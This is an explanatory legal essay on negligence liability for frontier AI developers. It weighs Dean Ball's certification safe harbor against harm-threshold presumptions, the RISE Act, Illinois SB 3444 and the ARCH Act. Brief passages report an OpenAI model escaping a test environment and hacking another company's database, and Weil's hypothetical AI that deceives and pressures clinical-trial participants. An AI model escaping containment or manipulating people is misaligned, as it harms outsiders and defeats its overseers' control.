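# Replacing Liability Safe Harbors for AI Developers with Rebuttable Presumptions Above a Harm Threshold

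## Negligence, safe harbors and presumptions

A liability safe harbor is a rule that frees a person or company from liability if they meet stated conditions. Several proposals in the United States would create one for developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems. A government-licensed private body would certify that a developer meets safety standards, and people later harmed by that developer's models could not sue it for negligence. In April 2025 the policy writer Dean Ball suggested a weaker version, in which the safe harbor would cover only harms below a set size. Above that size, the developer would have only a rebuttable presumption that it took reasonable care. How much either version would help a developer or hurt an injured person depends on how a lawsuit between them would go without it.

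Such a lawsuit falls under tort law, which lets injured people sue those who harmed them. Judges have developed most of it case by case, though legislatures can override any part of it. Each state has its own version, but the basic rules of negligence are much the same across the country.

Suppose a criminal uses a developer's model to disable a hospital's computer network. Ambulances have to go elsewhere, a patient dies on the longer journey, and the hospital spends weeks unable to send bills. Nobody finds the criminal. The patient's family and the hospital sue the developer.

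### What the plaintiff has to prove

Lawyers usually divide a negligence claim into duty, breach, causation and damage. The plaintiff must prove all four, and the usual standard for disputed facts is a preponderance of the evidence, which *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) defines as a likelihood of more than 50 percent. Under a standard California jury instruction, *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (Judicial Council of California, 2024), the plaintiff must prove that the defendant was negligent, that the plaintiff was harmed, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm.

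Duty is missing from that list because the judge decides it. By default, people owe reasonable care to those whom their conduct foreseeably puts at risk. A California court may make an exception only where public policy clearly supports one, after weighing factors such as the burden on the defendant and the availability of insurance. The question is harder when a third party causes the harm. According to rulings collected by the Judicial Council of California, a defendant ordinarily has no duty to protect one person from another's misconduct unless it has a special relationship with one of them, as a university has with its students. But a defendant who put the victim in peril cannot rely on the rule that nobody has to rescue a stranger. The parties in the hospital case will therefore first argue over how to describe the developer's conduct. The family will say that the developer helped create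 the danger by releasing a model that could attack networks, while the developer will say that it merely failed to stop a criminal it did not know of.

Breach means falling below the standard of care, the level of caution the law requires. Under the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (2025), the jury asks what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation. The test is objective. Choi expects courts to hold every AI modeler, whether hobbyist or paid expert, to what a reasonably prudent modeler would know, but not to cutting-edge research that practitioners have yet to adopt. Here the jury would consider whether the developer tested the model's hacking ability before release, and whether it watched for accounts using the model to break into computer systems.

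To prove causation, the victim must show that the attack would not have happened but for the developer's carelessness. The developer can answer that the criminal would have beaten any extra safeguard or switched to another model. There must also be a close enough connection between the carelessness and the harm to make liability fair, which lawyers call proximate cause. A criminal's act can break the chain of causation if nobody could have foreseen it, though courts have sometimes found hijackers' acts foreseeable. A more basic obstacle is that the victim of a cybercrime may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose AI it was, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*.

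A death clearly counts as damage, but the hospital's lost income may be what courts call purely economic loss, meaning money lost without injury to a person or to property. Courts often refuse to compensate such losses, as the California Supreme Court did in 2019 in litigation over a gas leak. A large cyberattack can therefore do far more damage than anyone could recover by suing for negligence.

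Some kinds of fault are more serious than ordinary carelessness. Gross negligence is the failure to use even slight care. A reckless defendant knows of a serious risk, or of facts that make it obvious, and goes ahead without precautions whose burden would be small compared with the risk. Lawmakers who limit liability for negligence often preserve it for gross negligence and recklessness. Strict liability doesn't require fault, so the defendant pays for the harm it caused however careful it was.

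### Where a frontier developer stands without a special statute

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan concludes that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. It covers more than selling a product. A developer can also be negligent in how it guards a model against theft, publishes it for anyone to download, or uses it inside the company. Harm from internal use is no longer hypothetical, since an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and hacked into another company's database.

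Courts have not settled whether products liability also applies. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products, sometimes without proof of fault, and no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) describes Garcia v. Character Technologies, in which a federal court in Florida was willing in 2025 to treat a chatbot as a product. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle that case and four related ones. Even if other courts follow, products liability would probably not cover a model that the developer never sold or distributed.

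Courts will probably apply negligence to AI developers rather than strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, the rule for storing explosives in a town. They have generally refused to apply strict liability of this kind to those who sell dangerous things, as opposed to those who use them. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, also excludes any activity in common use, and Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread quickly among developers. He thinks courts are right to be reluctant. A model might teach programming so well that a novice learns enough to empty someone's crypto wallet, and a developer that had to pay for every such theft would hold back useful abilities from everyone else. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, takes the opposite view, arguing that companies choose the right amount of precaution only when they bear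 the full cost of the harm they do to outsiders. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would sort harms into groups, some under negligence and others under stricter rules or none. These three positions concern what the law should be, not what courts are likely to do.

It is much less certain how courts will treat user misuse under negligence law. Some people in the industry argue that the developer of a base model should never be liable for it. Ramakrishnan calls that position indefensible, but he also thinks judges may need to dismiss many misuse claims early, by ruling that the developer owed no duty or that no reasonable jury could find a breach. Courts have made similar no-duty rulings before, holding that car dealers need not check whether their customers have a valid driver's license. States have split over whether gun manufacturers are liable for mass shootings,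 and van der Merwe and colleagues expect a similar split over AI. They add that developers will struggle to call criminal misuse unforeseeable, having themselves publicly warned that criminals could misuse their models.

If the hospital case gets past the judge, Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about what the jury will examine. Weil expects a narrow inquiry, like the one courts make when an SUV hits a pedestrian. They look at whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have been enough. Similarly, he expects them to check whether the developer used well-established safety practices, but not whether it should have built such a model at all. Ramakrishnan thinks the doctrine allows a broader inquiry. He argues that releasing a model that can attack infrastructure by itself demands greater caution and a stronger justification than releasing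 one that spots flaws in simple code. If Weil is right, a developer that follows established practice would usually win even without a safe harbor, so certification would mostly give it certainty and lower legal bills. If juries can consider the release itself, a certificate that covers only testing and monitoring could spare the developer from having to defend the release, the issue on which it was most likely to lose.

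The suits now in court have not settled these points. Most concern chatbots and individual victims, not harm on the scale of a crippled hospital. In a complaint excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a woman alleges that she gave OpenAI the name of a user who was generating false clinical reports about her and sending them to her family, and that the company chose not to intervene. OpenAI, sued over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, has argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A federal judge let a case over a man who killed his mother and himself go forward, but the ruling concerned overlap with state proceedings, not duty or breach, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). *AI Companies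 Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that causation will decide the negligence claims. Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI in October 2026, which Bernard and Hendrix (2026) analyze in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

Settlements slow the growth of precedent because they produce no ruling on the merits. When the American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law judges often follow, announced its project on *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* in 2024, the project's lead drafter said there was not yet enough case law to restate. Ramakrishnan is the other drafter, so his views may carry some weight with courts beyond the article itself. He suggests that when a model plainly malfunctions, for instance by urging a user to commit suicide, the jury could infer negligence from that behavior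 alone. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had been careful. Either rule would help plaintiffs considerably, though the idea fits a malfunction better than a model that follows a criminal's instructions.

### When the developer followed the rules

Violating a safety rule hurts a defendant in court much more than complying with one helps. Many courts presume that a company was negligent if it violated a statute meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. In California, under the rule in the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se*, the company can rebut that presumption only with evidence of a justification or excuse. The plaintiff still has to prove causation.

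A company that obeyed every regulation gets no matching presumption in its favor. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that, unless a legislature has provided otherwise, courts typically treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability. Choi describes compliance with voluntary standards as persuasive evidence of reasonable care, but not automatic proof. New Mexico judges similarly instruct juries in products cases that compliance with industry or government standards is evidence that a risk was acceptable "but it is not conclusive" (*13-1408. Strict liability; evidence*).

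The reason for this caution is that a whole industry can be careless. Because of this concern, California's Supreme Court restricted evidence of industry custom in design-defect suits in 2018. According to a summary by the law firm Severson & Werson, a manufacturer generally cannot use custom to show that it acted reasonably, but a jury may hear about it when weighing a design's risks and benefits. The weakness of official rules is that technology can advance faster than they do.

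Courts judge doctors and lawyers more leniently, by the customs of their profession, and following a recognized minority school of thought is enough. Choi thinks this standard arguably suits AI better than reasonableness does, because practices are still changing fast and experts disagree about them. However, courts would have to adopt the standard, and AI developers would need established customs. Choi found early AI standards too vague to help much. For example, the risk framework from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment." A certificate based on such standards would prove little about whether a model was safe around hospital networks.

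### Four degrees of protection

Legislators can give a certificate more weight than ordinary law does, and they can choose how much more. Suppose the developer in the hospital case held a valid certificate on the day of the attack.

The strongest protection is immunity, which defeats the claim whatever the plaintiff could prove, even with an email in which engineers admitted that the safeguards did not work. The best-known example online is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects internet services from many suits over what their users post. Lawyers doubt that it covers AI output, since the model produces the text, not a user. A developer with immunity can ask the judge to dismiss the case at the start, so the plaintiff would probably never see the company's internal test results.

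An affirmative defense can end the case just as completely, but the developer has to raise it and prove it. The Judicial Council's *CACI No. 405. Comparative Fault of Plaintiff* (2026) already requires a defendant who blames the victim to prove that the plaintiff was negligent and that this negligence was a substantial factor in the harm. That defense only reduces the damages, whereas a safe harbor written as an affirmative defense would eliminate them. The hospital's developer would have to show that it held the certificate and met the conditions attached to it. The family could dispute those facts, for example with evidence that the company had hidden a failed test from the certifying body. If the developer proved them anyway, it would win even if the jury thought it had been careless. The term "safe harbor" covers both this kind of defense and conditional immunity, so only the wording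 of a bill shows which one its sponsors mean.

Under a rebuttable presumption, the family can dispute whether the developer took reasonable care, as well as whether its paperwork was in order. A presumption is a conclusion the court must draw from a proven fact unless the other side meets a stated burden against it. Unlike California's presumption against defendants who break safety statutes, a presumption of reasonable care would favor the developer. Once the developer proved it held the certificate, the court would have to presume it had taken reasonable care until the family produced enough evidence to the contrary. The engineers' email could be enough. How much evidence the family needs depends on the burden the statute sets. Plaintiffs must already prove breach, so a loosely drafted presumption might add very little to the developer's protection.

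If legislators do nothing, the certificate is evidence of care, and the jury decides how much weight to give it. The developer's expert would explain what the certifying body tested. The family's expert might reply that the tests were done before the model had its hacking skills, and the jury could believe either expert.

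## The proposal and its main alternatives

The weight a certificate carries in court should depend partly on who issues it and how easily a developer can lose it. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) addresses both questions and offers legislators several versions of the legal protection for certified developers. Other proposals would protect developers in different circumstances. A federal bill would shield them when licensed professionals use their products, and an Illinois bill would have shielded them from liability for the largest harms. A model bill from an advocacy group would instead make developers liable for harms on that scale, however careful they had been.

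### How certification would work

Under Ball's proposal, Congress or a state legislature would first set up a commission to license private certifying bodies. A federal commission would include officials such as the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, alongside members chosen by Congress and the president. A state could reserve seats for its attorney general and the heads of its public research universities. The commission would judge whether applicants have the technical skill to check developers, but it would not have broad power to write rules. Ball wants to keep its role narrow to limit political interference. He expects industries that AI threatens, including law, health care and the media, to lobby any central regulator to slow the technology down.

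Each certifying body would write its own technical standards and tests. A developer could apply to any of them, or to none and remain under ordinary tort law. The certificate would cover the company rather than a particular model, since developers now update their models almost weekly. The body would audit each company once a year and could withdraw the certificate if the company stopped complying. Ball does not specify the standards, but he lists work that a governance system should encourage, such as checking training data for vulnerabilities and monitoring use for illicit requests. The result should be what he calls a heightened standard of care.

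Ball wants several bodies to compete, an idea he takes from a 2023 paper on "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark. (Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies the scheme would cover.) One body might specialize in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, while another might use AI agents to monitor compliance more cheaply. But competition could also lower standards if developers choose the most lenient body. To discourage this, Ball proposes that if the commission finds a body negligent, for example for ignoring violations, it can revoke the body's license, and every developer the body has certified loses its protection. This gives all developers, including careful ones, a reason to avoid lax bodies.

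Ball calls this a blunt instrument and expects the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. Even then, commissioners might prefer to overlook the misconduct if most of the industry had chosen the same body, because revoking its license would expose all those companies to lawsuits at once. Ball leaves open whether revocation would apply to harms that happened while the license was valid. In the hospital case, that could decide whether the family benefits from an investigation that their own lawsuit prompted.

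Staffing is another weak point, since many of the people qualified to run a certifying body will come from the companies it checks, and some will still own shares in them. Ball suggests requiring them to sell those shares, keeping recent industry employees off the board, or capping the proportion of staff with an industry background.

### What the certificate would buy

A certificate would protect a developer only from tort claims over user misuse. A visitor who slipped at the company's headquarters could still sue, as could someone with a claim under a civil rights or consumer protection statute. The developer would also remain liable for harm from its own use of a model. Ball's example is a model that escapes from a secure environment and injures outsiders, which is close to what happened at OpenAI in July 2026. A developer would also lose its protection from misuse claims if it was reckless,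 deceitful or grossly negligent.

Ball's first choice is a full safe harbor that applies however large the harm, because it gives developers the strongest reason to join. To win under it, the family in the hospital case would need evidence of something worse than ordinary carelessness, such as the engineers' email.

A legislature could instead end the safe harbor at a harm threshold. Ball suggests a limit of, for example, $500 million in property damage, or an unspecified number of deaths. Above the threshold, the developer could have either a rebuttable presumption that it took reasonable care or no protection. Ball warns in a footnote that a neutral party would have to estimate the damage before any lawsuit.

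Ball's remaining version replaces the safe harbor with a rebuttable presumption that would protect certified developers against "all claims." He probably means claims over harms of every size, not every kind of claim, since he has just limited the protection to user misuse. He thinks some companies might then decline to take part, but that most of the scheme's spirit would survive, especially if Congress enacted it.

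The plaintiff must prove at least gross negligence if the harm falls below the threshold, but only ordinary negligence if it falls above, provided the plaintiff can overcome any presumption. Suppose the criminal had attacked 300 hospitals in one night and caused $2 billion in damage. The developer could then be liable to every victim for an ordinary lapse in its safeguards, which would have given the first family no claim. Ball does not specify what would rebut the presumption, so two legislatures could both adopt his proposal and give developers very different amounts of protection.

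### Why Ball would take misuse away from the courts

Ball agrees that developers should bear some of the cost of misuse. If criminals used AI agents to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, he writes, the police would struggle to respond to each one, and the developer might be able to prevent them more efficiently. But he objects to using lawsuits to make developers prevent them.

Ball mainly argues that AI is a platform technology, like electricity, railroads or the telephone network, on which much of the economy will come to depend. The victim of a telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. A power company may have to pay if a badly maintained line starts a fire, but not for what a customer does with the electricity. Ball would treat AI the same way: Google would be liable if a poorly run data center exploded, but not if a customer misused its models. Economists usually want whoever creates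 a negative externality, a cost imposed on outsiders, to pay for it. Ball replies that a platform has so many uses that charging its provider for every harmful one would be like charging it for "the negative externalities of civilization itself."

Ball thinks the legal test of foreseeability makes this worse. A railroad can cause only certain kinds of accident, but people use intelligence for everything they do, so almost any harm is foreseeable to a company that sells it. He imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence, fences it off and sells the water. If the seller were liable for everything anyone did with that intelligence, he argues, nobody would stay in business for long.

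Ball also has practical complaints about tort law. Only about half of the compensation in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the federal program for vaccine injuries. Plaintiffs tend to sue whoever has the most money. Manus, an AI agent launched by a Chinese startup, ran partly on an Anthropic model, so Anthropic would have been the easiest target for anyone Manus harmed, whatever Anthropic's share of the blame. Most cases end in dismissal or settlement, so a handful of judges and juries with no expertise in AI could set the first real standards for it. Ball warns that one bad ruling could easily set the American industry back by more than a month while it competes with China.

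The comparison with telephones and electricity only partly supports Ball's argument. Many of those companies are among the most heavily regulated in the country, as he acknowledges, whereas certification would be optional for AI developers. A phone company also has little control over what callers say, while Ball lists monitoring for illicit requests among the tasks for which only a developer can take primary responsibility. The owner of the spring would be liable under negligence law only if careless, so that story is a better argument against strict liability than against negligence liability.

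His point about open-weight models is harder to answer. A developer that publishes its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, gives up most of its control over misuse, so a plaintiff can always argue that keeping them private would have been safer. If juries accepted that argument every time, negligence would amount to strict liability for open models. But negligence law requires only reasonable precautions, and a jury could decide that the benefits of publishing justified the risk.

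### What defenders of liability answer

Ball had earlier suggested a simpler arrangement in his newsletter. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (Hyperdimensional) proposed a safe harbor for companies that meet industry best practices and a larger role for contracts between developers and their customers. A commenter called Cullen objected that contracts do little for bystanders who never signed one. When a careless developer injures a stranger, a safe harbor leaves the loss with the stranger, who could have done much less than the developer to prevent it. Cullen also wanted juries to stay free to reject industry standards, because companies write them in their own interest, but was more favorable to standards with public oversight. Ball's April framework partly meets that objection, since a government commission licenses the bodies that write the standards.

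In his reply on Hyperdimensional, Ball questioned whether negligence suits make companies safer at all, and said a wide empirical literature gives reason to doubt it. In the essay, he argued that liability is especially weak against catastrophes because managers avoid thinking about losses that large. If he is right, allowing negligence claims only above a harm threshold would restore them where they deter least, though victims might still be compensated.

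Ramakrishnan would let judges dismiss many misuse claims early, but not all of them, which puts him between Ball and the strongest supporters of liability. According to Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Ramakrishnan, van der Merwe and Anderljung see tort law mostly as a way to fill gaps until the government regulates AI properly. Ball would lift some tort liability before then, for companies that accept private oversight. Ramakrishnan and Ball also worked together on a paper about regulating AI companies rather than individual models.

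Weil thinks tort law should be the main tool for managing AI risk. He accepts that AI may bring large benefits to people who never pay for it, but he would reward those benefits with grants, tax credits or prizes instead of letting developers avoid paying for the harm they cause. Developers usually know better than a regulator which precautions are worth taking, so he would make them liable and let them choose. A jury also has an advantage over anyone who sets standards in advance, because it can examine how a particular system failed. Weil wrote before Ball's paper appeared, but these arguments apply almost as well to private certifying bodies as to government agencies.

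Weil's plan for catastrophes conflicts more directly with a safe harbor for small harms. A company that caused $1 trillion in damage would be judgment-proof, or unable to pay the full damages a court might award. Weil would therefore charge developers for the risk of catastrophe when something smaller goes wrong. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and pressures 100 people into joining, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. Weil concedes that courts now usually require malice or recklessness for such awards and dislike large multiples of the actual harm, here 200 to 1.

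Ball's safe harbor might not cover the clinical trial, because the system malfunctioned and nobody misused it, but it would cover small cases of misuse. If a terrorist used a model to make a pathogen that killed three people but could have killed millions, Weil would want the damages in the families' lawsuit to reflect the risk of millions of deaths. With a $500 million threshold and a death threshold above three, a certified developer that had only been negligent would owe the families nothing.

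Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, object to safe harbors more generally. They were responding to a draft report for California rather than to Ball, and the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, published their comments without adopting them as its own position. They write that granting a safe harbor in return for transparency and third-party verification would be historically unusual and would leave companies with much less reason to take precautions that nobody had expressly required. They also point out that companies have little reason to insure against harms they will never have to pay for, so a safe harbor would weaken insurers' incentive to measure the risks. Ball's certificate is supposed to require more than transparency, but under a full safe harbor a developer would still gain little in court by going beyond what its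 certifying body asked.

Weil and Arnold are less worried about excessive lawsuits over extreme harms, because such harms are rare and easy to recognize. They accept that limits on liability may make sense where injuries are common even when everyone is careful, as in health care. Their reasoning gives some support to treating large harms differently from small ones, but much less to protecting developers across the board.

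### Protection when professionals use AI

The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), or RISE Act, makes a developer's protection depend on who uses the product. Under the bill, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced, a developer would be immune from civil liability for an AI product's errors when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client. The professional must hold a license, owe clients a duty of care and exercise independent judgment, as doctors and lawyers do. An error could be a false or misleading output whose harm a reasonable developer could foresee, or a failure to do something the product is claimed to do.

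To qualify, the developer must publish two documents before deployment and keep them up to date. The model card describes things such as the product's training data, performance and limitations, at least as rigorously as competitors do. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior, including hidden prompts. The developer may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must give a written reason for each redaction. It must also tell professionals clearly how the product is known to fail and what it is suited for.

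Recklessness and willful misconduct end the immunity. Gross negligence is not listed, so a grossly negligent developer might keep protection that Ball would remove. The developer has 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure. If it misses that deadline, it loses immunity for any harm the delay causes. State law still governs claims based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional work.

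The Senate bill has no certifying body or harm threshold, and it does not require the product to pass a safety test, so a developer could honestly publish poor results and still be immune. The bill does not change the professional's own liability, so a patient could still sue a doctor who relied on a bad AI diagnosis. That works better for isolated mistakes than widespread ones. If the same hidden flaw misled thousands of doctors, each might have acted reasonably, and their patients could find that nobody was liable.

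The bill would do nothing for the developer in the hospital case, because the criminal was not a professional serving a client.

### Illinois SB 3444: a shield for the largest harms

Ball's threshold reduces protection as harm grows. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), better known as SB 3444, would have done the opposite by protecting developers only from liability for "critical harms," meaning at least $1 billion in property damage, or the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill in February 2026.

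SB 3444 covered a harm only if it was large enough and the model caused or materially enabled it in one of two ways. The first was through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and the second was through conduct by the model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. Ball would leave developers liable when a model escapes and causes harm by itself, but SB 3444 covered autonomous conduct. It might not have covered even a huge version of the hospital attack if a criminal had directed the model throughout.

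A developer would keep the shield if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The protocol had to summarize how the developer tested for dangers, protected its models from theft and would respond to a critical harm. The Illinois General Assembly text set no minimum standard for these measures. It required the developer to have followed its protocol "prior to the release" of the model, so a developer that later neglected its monitoring plan might still have qualified. A developer needed neither document for a model it reasonably expected to be no different in capability or risk from one it had already evaluated.

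A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by European Union safety requirements or by letting a US federal agency evaluate its models. Qualifying did not require review by a licensed private body. The shield would have lapsed if the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

Under this design, a negligent developer could have owed more for an accident that killed 99 people than for one that killed 100. The usual argument for shielding companies from their largest liabilities is that no company could insure against them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, for example, limits what nuclear operators have to pay, but as Weil explains, it also requires them to buy insurance up to that limit, and the government regulates nuclear plants strictly. SB 3444 had no insurance requirement or fund for victims. Weil thinks even the nuclear arrangement would be wrong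 for AI, because engineers know how to make a reactor safe but not an arbitrarily capable AI system.

OpenAI backed the bill. Miller (2026), in *It's just a bill*, quotes a Wired report from that April calling this a shift in strategy, since the company had mostly opposed bills that would have made AI companies liable. An OpenAI spokesperson told Wired that the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while getting the technology to people and businesses.

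Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, said that transparency laws should not provide a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Weil told Munis that the bill's approach was "pretty indefensible" because companies would get near-total protection in return for very little. The law professor Anat Lior added that liability for highly dangerous activities does not typically depend on the defendant's state of mind, and that it would be very hard to prove anyone had caused an AI disaster intentionally.

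"We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI wrote in May in testimony to the Illinois Senate, which Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* published in part. She explained that OpenAI had supported the bill as a step toward consistent national rules, and that some people had taken its silence on the safe harbor as an endorsement. But supporting the bill is hard to separate from supporting the safe harbor, because the bill did not order developers to publish anything and its disclosure requirements were mainly conditions for getting the safe harbor. Cunningham had also described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI," according to Transformer.

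SB 3444 never reached a vote of the full Senate. The Illinois General Assembly's official history, *SB3444* (2026), records three extensions of the bill's committee deadline before it returned to the Assignments Committee on May 22. In July, BillTrack50 (2026) still showed that as the last action.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a different Illinois bill, SB 315, which requires the largest developers to follow a safety framework and undergo outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed it that summer (Zimmermann, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, 2026). Only the attorney general can enforce it, and it does not give victims a right to sue, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

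### Strict liability for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, uses a similar threshold to make developers more liable. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published it in July 2026 as a model for state legislatures. The act would declare the development and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, making developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm whether or not they had a certificate.

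Harm would count as catastrophic if it included at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness for at least 500 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Separate incidents within 12 months could be counted together, so a model that killed two people a week would reach the threshold in 50 weeks. Significant disruption of critical infrastructure would also qualify, regardless of the number of victims or amount of damage. The family in the hospital case might therefore have a strict liability claim over a single death if they could persuade a court that the hospital's network was critical infrastructure.

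Liability would extend to every company that contributed to the model. If one frontier developer trained a base model and another fine-tuned it, victims could collect the full amount from either, and the company that paid could seek a share from the other. For five years, a company that released open weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any version that others deployed or derived. The bill has no exception for user misuse. It also voids any contract that would make a customer cover the developer's liability.

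Cloud providers, universities, ordinary users and businesses that only deploy a frontier model would be exempt from the new liability unless a frontier developer controls them. They could still face claims under other laws. Developers could too, since the Future of Life Institute bill preserves negligence and products liability, including for harms below the threshold.

The family would no longer have to show what a reasonable developer would have done, but they would still have to prove that the model caused the death. After the largest disasters, the developer might be unable to pay the damages. Weil proposes charging developers for catastrophic risk in smaller cases and requiring them to buy insurance. The model bill does neither, so compensation would depend on what developers can pay.

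### The designs compared

| Design | Who is protected | From which claims | Below the threshold | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball: full safe harbor (no threshold) | Certified developers | Tort claims over user misuse | Safe harbor | Safe harbor |
| Ball: safe harbor, then presumption (for example, $500 million or a number of deaths) | Certified developers | Tort claims over user misuse | Safe harbor | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care |
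| Ball: safe harbor, then no protection (same example) | Certified developers | Tort claims over user misuse | Safe harbor | Existing tort law |
| Ball: presumption for all claims (no threshold) | Certified developers | Tort claims over user misuse | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care |
| RISE Act (no threshold) | Developers that publish and update the required documents | Civil claims over errors when a licensed professional uses the product for a client | Immunity, except for recklessness or willful misconduct | Immunity, with the same exceptions |
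| Illinois SB 3444 ($1 billion, or 100 deaths or serious injuries) | Frontier developers that publish a safety protocol and transparency report, or qualify by another route | Claims over harm from weapons of mass destruction or a model's autonomous criminal conduct | Existing law | No liability unless the developer acted intentionally or recklessly |
| ARCH Act (100 deaths, 500 injuries, more than $1 billion, or disruption of critical infrastructure) | Not frontier developers; unaffiliated deployers, suppliers and users are exempt | The Act's own strict liability claims | Existing law | Strict liability for frontier developers, in addition to existing law |

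## What a presumption of reasonable care does in a lawsuit

Ball does not say how much evidence an injured person would need to overcome a presumption of reasonable care. If a legislature left that to the ordinary rules on presumptions, the person would usually need no more evidence than any other negligence plaintiff, so the presumption would change very few cases.

### Two burdens

"Burden of proof" can refer to either of two duties. A party with the burden of production must bring enough evidence on a point for a reasonable jury to find in its favor. If it doesn't, the judge decides the point against it without sending it to the jury. A party with the burden of persuasion must convince the jury, in most civil cases by a preponderance of the evidence. This burden matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced. If jurors think a developer was exactly as likely to have been careful as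 careless, the party with the burden of persuasion loses.

The California Law Revision Commission explained how these burdens move in its 1965 comments on the state's Evidence Code (reproduced in Ford Motor Company's *Motion for Judicial Notice*, 2020). At the start of a case, the same party has both burdens on a given point. The burden of production can shift to the other side if the first party presents evidence so strong that nobody could reasonably disbelieve it without an answer, or proves a fact that triggers a presumption. Under section 521 of the code, whoever alleges carelessness has the burden of persuasion on it, so the hospital and the patient's family would begin their suit with both burdens on breach.

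### Two theories of presumptions

Once someone proves one fact (the basic fact), a presumption requires the court to conclude another (the presumed fact). For example, if someone proves that they mailed a letter, a California court must presume that it arrived. For an AI developer, the basic fact would be that it has a valid certificate, and the presumed fact would be that it took reasonable care.

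Courts presume that a mailed letter arrived, but scholars have long disagreed about what should happen when the addressee testifies that it never came. Justice Sullivan of the Indiana Supreme Court, in *Richard & Gail Schultz v. Ford Motor Company* (2006), traces the dispute to two Harvard professors. One of them, James Bradley Thayer, writing in the late 19th century, saw a presumption as a shortcut. Courts had noticed that mailed letters usually arrive, so they stopped asking for proof each time. Under his theory, which lawyers call the bursting-bubble theory, the addressee's testimony ends the presumption. A Missouri court in 1906 compared presumptions to bats, "flitting in the twilight but disappearing in the sunshine of actual facts." Once the presumption is gone, the jury decides whether to believe the addressee, bearing in mind that most letters do arrive.

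A generation later, Edmund Morgan argued that a presumption should shift the burden of persuasion too. The addressee would have to convince the jury that the letter probably never arrived, and jurors who could not decide would have to find that it had. Morgan reasoned that courts and legislatures often create presumptions to serve a policy, and that a policy strong enough to decide a case when nobody offers contrary evidence should also decide it when jurors cannot.

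The main complaint about Thayer's theory is that almost any contrary evidence can eliminate the presumption. Dissenting in *Speck v. Sarver* (1942), Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court pointed out that even perjury that no juror believed could do this. But under Morgan's theory, a party whose evidence is as good as the other side's can still lose. When Congress was considering federal rules of evidence in 1973, the House Judiciary Committee thought Thayer's theory made presumptions too weak and Morgan's made them too strong. Congress eventually chose Thayer's.

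### The federal and California rules

*Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, in the Federal Rules of Evidence, requires the party facing a presumption to produce evidence against it, but leaves the burden of persuasion on the party that had it originally. Congress can make exceptions by statute, so it could give certified AI developers a stronger presumption. The federal default would rarely matter for a presumption created by a state, because Rule 302, which the U.S. Code's *Presumptions in Civil Actions and Proceedings* sets out beside Rule 301, requires a federal court hearing a state-law claim to give a presumption about that claim the same effect the state does.

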